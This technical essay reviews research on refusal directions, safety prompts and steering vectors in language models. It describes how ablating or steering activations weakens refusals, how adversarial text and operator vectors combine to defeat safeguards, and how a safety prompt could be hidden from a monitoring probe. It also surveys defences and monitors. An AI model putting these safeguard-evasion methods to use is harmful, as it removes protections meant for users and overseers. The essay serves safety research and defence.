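The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it could represent the judgement that a request is harmful, the decision to refuse it, or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the judgement from the decision by examining cases where the model made mistakes. They compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the whole input, which comes after the markers that the chat format adds.

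At the last token of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the full input, they were closer to those for harmless requests that the model accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. So the activations reflected harmfulness at the end of the request and whether the model accepted or refused at the end of the input. Zhao and colleagues extracted a direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and in Llama 2 the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1.

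Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so researchers needed another test to distinguish their effects. They added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

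A reader of the team's forum post objected that "No" is an answer, not a refusal to answer. One of the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may mainly make the model produce words associated with refusing, such as "No" or "Sorry", rather than represent a deeper decision to decline. The direction would then explain even less of what a safety prompt does.

A safety prompt could make a model refuse more often by making requests seem more harmful or by lowering the level of harm at which the model refuses. Subtracting a refusal vector at the last token might offset either change in the first few words of the answer, but it would leave any change in the model's judgement of the request at earlier tokens. Plots by Zheng and colleagues suggest that safety prompts do little to improve recognition of harm, but the plots cover only the last input token. Also measuring how the safety prompt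 shifts activations at the end of the user's request would show whether it changes the model's judgement of harm.

Newer models show a related separation between refusing a request and judging whether something is morally wrong. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared the directions for these two decisions just before the model's answer and found a cosine of 0.10 in OLMo-3-7B and 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B. In OLMo-3-7B, ablating the refusal direction cut refusals on the test requests from 25% to zero, but the model's score on moral judgements only fell from 0.75 to 0.73. An ablated model can therefore keep much of the understanding it needs to obey a written rule against causing harm, which may be why Llama-2's safety prompt still worked after ablation.

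Context can also change how readily a model refuses requests it recognizes as harmful. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same harmful requests with and without descriptions of software tools that could carry them out. Even when the models were instructed to reply in ordinary conversation, the tool descriptions lowered refusal rates in all eight, from 94% to 40% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 94% to 85% in Gemma-4-12B. Harmfulness was still easy to read from the activations, but the models needed a stronger signal of harm before they refused.

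Rodríguez and colleagues compared individual neurons in seven models and found that partly different groups supported the representation of harm in plain conversation and in tool use. A correction for a safety prompt may therefore be wrong if it was measured in plain conversation and the same system prompt later also describes tools.

### What ablation leaves readable

Ablating a direction is a common but sometimes misleading way to test whether a model needs the information that direction carries. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why, using linear probes trained to read simple facts from small models, such as how deeply nested a bracket is or whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Jiang ablated the direction that a probe used, then trained a new probe on the remaining activations. The new probes were as accurate as the old ones. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 in a transformer tracking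 brackets and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in another type of model tracking odd and even counts.

Suppose a model stores a fact y, which is 0 or 1, in two coordinates, as (y, y), and a probe reads only the first. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so a new probe can read y from the second coordinate. If the model also uses the second coordinate, its behaviour doesn't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it never depended on y. If the model uses only the first, its behaviour collapses even though y is still readable. Neither result shows whether the model could work without y.

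To test that, Jiang removed one direction after another until no linear probe could beat chance. Relative accuracy fell by 71% and 89% in two pretrained models, but by less than 3% when Jiang removed the same number of random directions.

The result does not transfer directly to refusal directions, because they are differences of means rather than probe directions. In the example, the average activation is (1, 1) when y is 1 and (0, 0) when y is 0, so the difference of means is (1, 1). Ablating this direction turns every activation into (0, 0), which removes all information about y. More generally, ablating the difference between two averages makes them equal, which is the condition in *LEACE* for making linear probes fail.

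But this applies only to the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, and only at the layer and token where the researchers measured the averages. At other layers and tokens, the difference between the two averages may point in another direction, as the separate harmfulness direction suggests. Ablating the refusal direction u also leaves the part of the prompt's average shift b that is perpendicular to u. A linear probe could use that part to detect the prompt, unless it is zero.

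### Steering against false refusals

*SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2025) tried to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room. It computed a steering direction from the difference in mean activations between 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions. A simple classifier then used the model's activations to label each new request harmful or harmless. *SCANS* steered the model toward refusal if the label was harmful and away from refusal otherwise.

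Averaged over two Llama-2 and two Vicuna models, the refusal rates were:

| Requests | No steering | SCANS |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (XSTest) | 32.5% | 7.8% |
| Harmless (OKTest) | 28.1% | 1.7% |
| Harmful (XSTest) | 96.4% | 92.9% |
| Harmful (AdvBench) | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Harmful (Malicious) | 92.3% | 98.3% |

Cao and colleagues report that SCANS reduced false refusals by 24.7% on XSTest and 26.3% on OKTest, but these figures are percentage points. In relative terms, SCANS removed about three quarters of the false refusals on XSTest and nearly all of them on OKTest.

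The effect on harmful requests was mixed. On XSTest, all four models refused fewer of them, by 1 to 6.5 points. The higher average on the Malicious set came from the Vicuna models, especially the smaller one, whose refusal rate rose from 76% to 98%. Llama-2-13B's rate fell from 100% to 97%.

SCANS shows that a refusal vector can correct a model's behaviour when a separate step determines whether to add or subtract it for each request. That doesn't mean a fixed subtraction would work, because subtracting the vector from every request would have made the model less likely to refuse harmful ones. The vector also came from the model's trained response to harm rather than from a system prompt.

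## Who could cancel a safety prompt this way, and what limits them?

To subtract a safety prompt's effect, someone must be able to change the model's activations while it runs. Most people who can do this control the whole model, so they could leave out the prompt instead. Those who can't leave it out usually can't change the activations either.

### What each kind of access allows

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls its system prompt. Deleting the safety prompt restores the unprompted model exactly, including its cache. Subtracting the prompt's influence takes more work and only approximates that result, and editing a single token had little effect in Xu's test. If the unprompted model still refuses, cancelling the safety prompt would not help, and the user would have to weaken the model's trained refusals, for instance by ablating the refusal direction.

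Users of a hosted model can send it only text. The developer Goedecke points out on a personal website that they can't access the model's weights or activations, so only OpenAI could offer steering for GPT-5.5. Text does affect activations indirectly. Goyal and Daumé III (2026) found in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that adversarial text moved the activations of harmful requests toward those of harmless ones.

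A few services give customers an intermediate level of access. Neuronpedia, a website for studying how language models work internally, lets visitors steer chat and reasoning models, and its documentation explains how to upload their own vectors. But its models include versions of Gemma and Llama that anyone can download, so the service mainly saves users the trouble of running them.

Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, used to offer a steering API too. According to its *Our Approach to Safety*, the company removed features linked to harmful content, filtered inputs and outputs, and let safety researchers request access to the removed features. Goodfire has since deprecated its demo and API, according to a February 2026 update to its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Many commercial APIs cache long prompts, but customers generally can't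 read or edit the stored keys and values.

Subtraction would matter more if a company let customers steer a closed model while keeping its own safety prompt in place. Even then, customers would have trouble measuring the vector to subtract, because that requires running the model without the prompt, which they couldn't remove. A vector from another model would be a poor substitute, because two models generally arrange their activations differently. Noël found that even within one model, directions measured with different wordings matched poorly. A customer could still try to steer the model away from refusal in general, which gives the provider a reason to filter inputs and outputs, as Goodfire did.

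### When an operator's own steering weakens safety

An operator can also weaken a safety prompt by accident. Steering vectors can adjust a model's tone or format with little compute, and an operator who uses one usually adds it to every request. If the vector points partly away from refusal, it offsets some of the safety prompt's effect, and users with access only to text can take advantage of the weaker safeguard.

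Suppose again that a model refuses when its refusal score is above 1, and that a plainly harmful request scores 4 with the safety prompt in place. Adversarial wording lowers the score by 1.75, and the operator's formatting vector lowers it by 1.5. Either one alone leaves the score above 2, so the model refuses. Together they lower it to 0.75, and the model answers.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of accident in *Steering Externalities*. They acted as a developer who steers a model to make it more useful and then opens it to the public. One vector made the model more willing to answer, and the other made it produce JSON, a standard data format. They built both vectors entirely from harmless requests, using the method of Stolfo and colleagues for the JSON vector.

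The willingness vector raised Llama-3-8B's compliance with 400 harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. It also reduced refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero. Some loss of safety is unsurprising because this vector came from a contrast between refusing and complying. The JSON vector did not come from such a contrast, but it still raised Llama-2-7B's compliance from 0% to 11.5%. On requests generated by an automated text-only attack, Llama-2-7B complied with 77% unsteered, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the willingness vector.

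Xiong and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model of refusal. Suppose a model refuses when w·h is high enough, where h is the activation and w is a direction that indicates harm. Adding a steering vector v at strength α changes the score to

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

The last term is the same for every request, so if it is negative, the operator has subtracted a constant from every refusal score, as someone trying to cancel a safety prompt would. The researchers also found that steering changed the model's predictions most in the first few words of an answer, where a model usually starts to refuse or comply.

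An operator could easily miss the damage to safety in ordinary tests. Goyal and Daumé III used five steering methods to reduce false refusals in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The training examples included harmful requests that the model should still refuse. For plainly worded harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B's safety score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.97 before steering and between 0.87 and 0.98 afterwards, depending on the method. With adversarial text added, steering lowered the score from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36. The other three models also became less safe under adversarial text, but by less.

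### Which vectors do the damage?

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict which vectors are dangerous. They steered six models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, toward traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. The success rate of simple text attacks rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50, depending on the trait and the model. The change was usually less than 15 points for harmful requests with no attack.

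A trait's meaning was a poor guide to how steering toward it would affect attacks. Steering toward coordination with other AI systems, for instance, made the models harder to attack. The cosine between the vector and the refusal direction was a much better predictor. It explained at least 85% of the variation in how strongly a vector affected one kind of attack in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest. The relationship was steepest in the largest model, where each 0.1 decrease in cosine was associated with an extra 19 points of attack success per unit of steering strength.

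But overlap with one refusal direction can't be the whole explanation. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering in a random direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Steering with features that represent harmless concepts had about as large an effect. The random directions barely overlapped with the refusal direction, because in 4,096 dimensions the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. They may have disturbed something else in the model that refusal depends on.

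In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Li and Kasneci asked whether an operator could remove the dangerous part of a vector and keep the useful part. They steered three models toward corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. For each vector, they measured how often the model gave unsafe answers to plain harmful requests and to six kinds of text attack.

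The averages over all behaviours and attacks were:

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed from vector | Corrected vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The worst combination of behaviour and attack was much worse than the average. In Llama it reached 51.2% with the original vectors, compared with 4.7% for the worst attack on the unsteered model. In Qwen2.5-7B it reached 63.5%, up from 43.5%. (The paper's text gives 63% as the size of the increase, but it is the level after steering.)

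Removing the usual refusal direction from the vectors helped only a little, so Li and Kasneci's correction, called CAST, learns which direction to remove. If v is the steering vector and r is the learned direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected vector is

v − (v·r) r

rescaled to the length of v. Training adjusts r to meet three requirements:

- On harmful requests, the steered model should be at least as likely to produce words typical of refusals as the unsteered model.
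- On prompts about the steered behaviour, its answers should stay close to those with the original vector.
- On harmless requests, it should be no more likely to refuse than the unsteered model.

On average, the corrected vectors changed the steered behaviour 88% as much as the originals in Qwen2.5-14B, 105% as much in Qwen2.5-7B and 113% as much in Llama. They also worked against three kinds of attack that were not included in the training. False refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous were at most 3.2 percentage points above the unsteered level.

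Li and Kasneci conclude that the part of a vector that harms safety is largely separable from the part that does the intended work. Their results support this in practice, but the correction seems to do more than remove a harmful part, because in both Qwen models it made attacks less successful than with no steering. A two-dimensional example shows how removing a learned direction can do this. Let the first coordinate be refusal and the second the intended behaviour, with steering vector v = (−1, 2) and learned direction r = (0.8, −0.6). Then v·r = −2, and the correction gives (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.34, 1.79) after rescaling. The rescaled vector keeps nearly all of its intended effect but pushes toward refusal instead of away from it.

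The result also depends on the second and third requirements. When the researchers dropped both for one Llama vector, false refusals rose by 50 points and the steered behaviour reversed.

Reversing the vector mostly made the Qwen models safer, but in Llama both directions often made attacks more successful. Llama's results are therefore also inconsistent with steering only subtracting a constant from a refusal score, because reversing the vector would then make the model safer. An operator can't assume that a vector is safe because its opposite is dangerous.

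*OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) proposes another correction, which looks for a replacement vector that affects later activations as the original does on prompts about the intended behaviour, but leaves them unchanged on harmful prompts. In one test, steering Qwen2.5-7B toward corrigibility raised compliance with harmful requests from 28.7% to 45.0%, and the new vector brought it back to about the unsteered level or below. The method has to be run again for each new vector, and it fails if the intended behaviour and the side effect are too closely linked.

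These experiments measure trained refusal and don't isolate the effect of a safety prompt. Zheng and colleagues found that safety prompts move activations partly toward refusal, so a vector that pushes the other way should offset some of that movement. Operators usually steer every token, so the effect could be larger than that of Xu's single edit. But Llama-2's safety prompt still worked after researchers ablated the refusal direction, so part of the prompt's influence might survive steering.

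An operator could test whether a steering vector cancels a safety prompt in a particular model by running the same safe and unsafe requests with the prompt alone, the vector alone, both, and neither. If the prompt reduces harmful answers much less when the vector is present, the vector is cancelling some of the prompt's effect. Xiong and colleagues advise developers to test the steered model for safety before release, and again whenever the vector, its strength or the layers it acts on change. The tests are worth repeating for each model because *SteeringSafety*, an evaluation of steering methods on three models, found that severe losses of safety depended on the combination of method, model and goal.

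### Which defences don't depend on the prompt?

Any defence that works without a safety prompt also works after someone perfectly cancels the prompt, but a person who can edit activations may be able to attack that defence too.

Refusal learned in training is the most important of these defences, and its strength varies between models. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) gave 550 harmful instructions to nine ordinary chat models. Llama-3.1-8B refused 98.2% of them, Yi-6B 81.3% and Llama-3.2-1B 79.5%. An operator who relies on a prompt to make up for the weaker training of the last two would lose more if the prompt were cancelled.

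Abu Shairah and colleagues also tried to strengthen refusal by editing the weights. Their method, Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI), changes every matrix W that writes to the residual stream to

W + α s mᵀ

where s is the refusal direction, m is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength. The added matrix has rank one, which means that all its outputs lie along a single direction, here s. For an input x, the edit adds α(m·x) units of s to the output, so the size of the push depends on the input. Since m·x is the average of the original output's coordinates, it could even be negative, which would push that input away from refusal. The formula alone doesn't guarantee more refusals, so the evidence has to come from tests.

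In tests, Yi-6B's refusals of harmful instructions rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, and Llama-3.2-1B's from 79.5% to 92.7%. On one set of adversarial requests, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers fell from 90.7% to 36.7%. Scores on general ability changed little, though the smallest model complied with 91.4% of harmless requests, down from 98.6%. Because the change is in the weights, cancelling a system prompt doesn't remove it, but anyone who has the weights can undo the change.

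*LLM-VA* (2026) changes the weights differently. It builds on the finding that a model's judgement of whether a request is safe and its decision to answer lie along nearly perpendicular directions, much as Zhao and colleagues found for harmfulness and refusal. It aligns these directions so that the decision to answer depends on the safety judgement. In tests on 12 models, it balanced refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones better than the best competing method, and kept about 96% of the models' usefulness.

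*AlphaSteer* (2025) leaves the model's weights unchanged. It learns a matrix M and adds the vector Mh to the activation h. Training makes Mh almost zero for harmless requests and close to a refusal vector for malicious ones. A fixed refusal vector, which is the same for every request, makes a model refuse too many harmless ones. In tests by Aravindan and colleagues, one such vector reduced Qwen2.5-7B's harmful answers from 32.5% to 14.1%, but also reduced its full answers to harmless requests from 56.3% to 38.4%.

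For example, suppose activations have two coordinates, and the second is 0 for harmless requests and about 1 for malicious ones. A matrix whose output is the refusal vector times the second coordinate would add nothing to a harmless activation at (3, 0) and the full refusal vector to a malicious one at (3, 1). It would add only a fifth of the refusal vector to a disguised malicious request at (3, 0.2).

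*AlphaSteer* should still work after someone cancels the system prompt, if the resulting activations resemble the unprompted ones its matrix can handle. Subtracting a fixed vector also couldn't cleanly remove what AlphaSteer adds, because that differs between requests. However, an edit that made harmful requests look harmless before the matrix acted on them would disable the defence.

Developers can also train a model to withstand edits to its activations. In latent adversarial training, they disturb the activations during training and teach the model to behave safely anyway. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) supports the approach, and Abu Shairah and colleagues mention later work that trains models to withstand ablation of the refusal direction. Of these defences, only this kind of training is aimed directly at someone who can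 change activations, though a model trained against small disturbances may still fail under larger ones.

### Watching the activations and the text

An operator can also monitor activations for signs that refusal has weakened. *RAS* compares a modified model's activations on harmful prompts with refusal directions from the official version. Across 18 modified models from three families, its score had a correlation of 0.934 with how well the models avoided harmful answers. In one of the exceptions, a modified Gemma model had lower alignment with the refusal direction than the official version but complied with fewer harmful requests (7.6% against 23.0%).

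*RAS* is a tool for checking versions of a model before release, not for watching live traffic. In an interview with Latent Space, Goodfire staff described small probes for live use that read activations with almost no delay, and safety filters that check each token. A probe for harmful content could still work without the safety prompt, because models learn during training to recognise harm. A linear probe for the prompt itself would be easier to defeat, because subtracting the average shift the prompt causes in activations can hide the prompt from the probe.

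An operator can limit activations as well as monitor them. Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration, made with Anthropic, of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with "activation capping", which stops activations from going past a set point along a chosen direction. Neuronpedia describes the capped model as better at avoiding harmful responses. If a steering vector accidentally pushes activations in that direction, a cap applied afterward could undo the push, though the demonstration doesn't test this.

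Checks outside the model don't depend on its activations. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) warns that someone could reverse a direction that improves safety, and recommends checking the model's output as well. A separate filter that reads the request and the answer would work equally well whether a safety prompt had failed, an operator's vector had offset it or someone had subtracted its effect. The filter has to run where users can't remove it, so it offers no protection once someone has their own copy of the model.

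Outside checks matter most for rules that exist only in the system prompt. If someone cancels a general instruction to refuse harmful requests, the model's training still provides some protection. But the model hasn't been trained to refuse to discuss a particular bank's competitors. If the bank has a rule against this, it would need a check written for that rule, because a general filter for harmful content wouldn't detect a violation.
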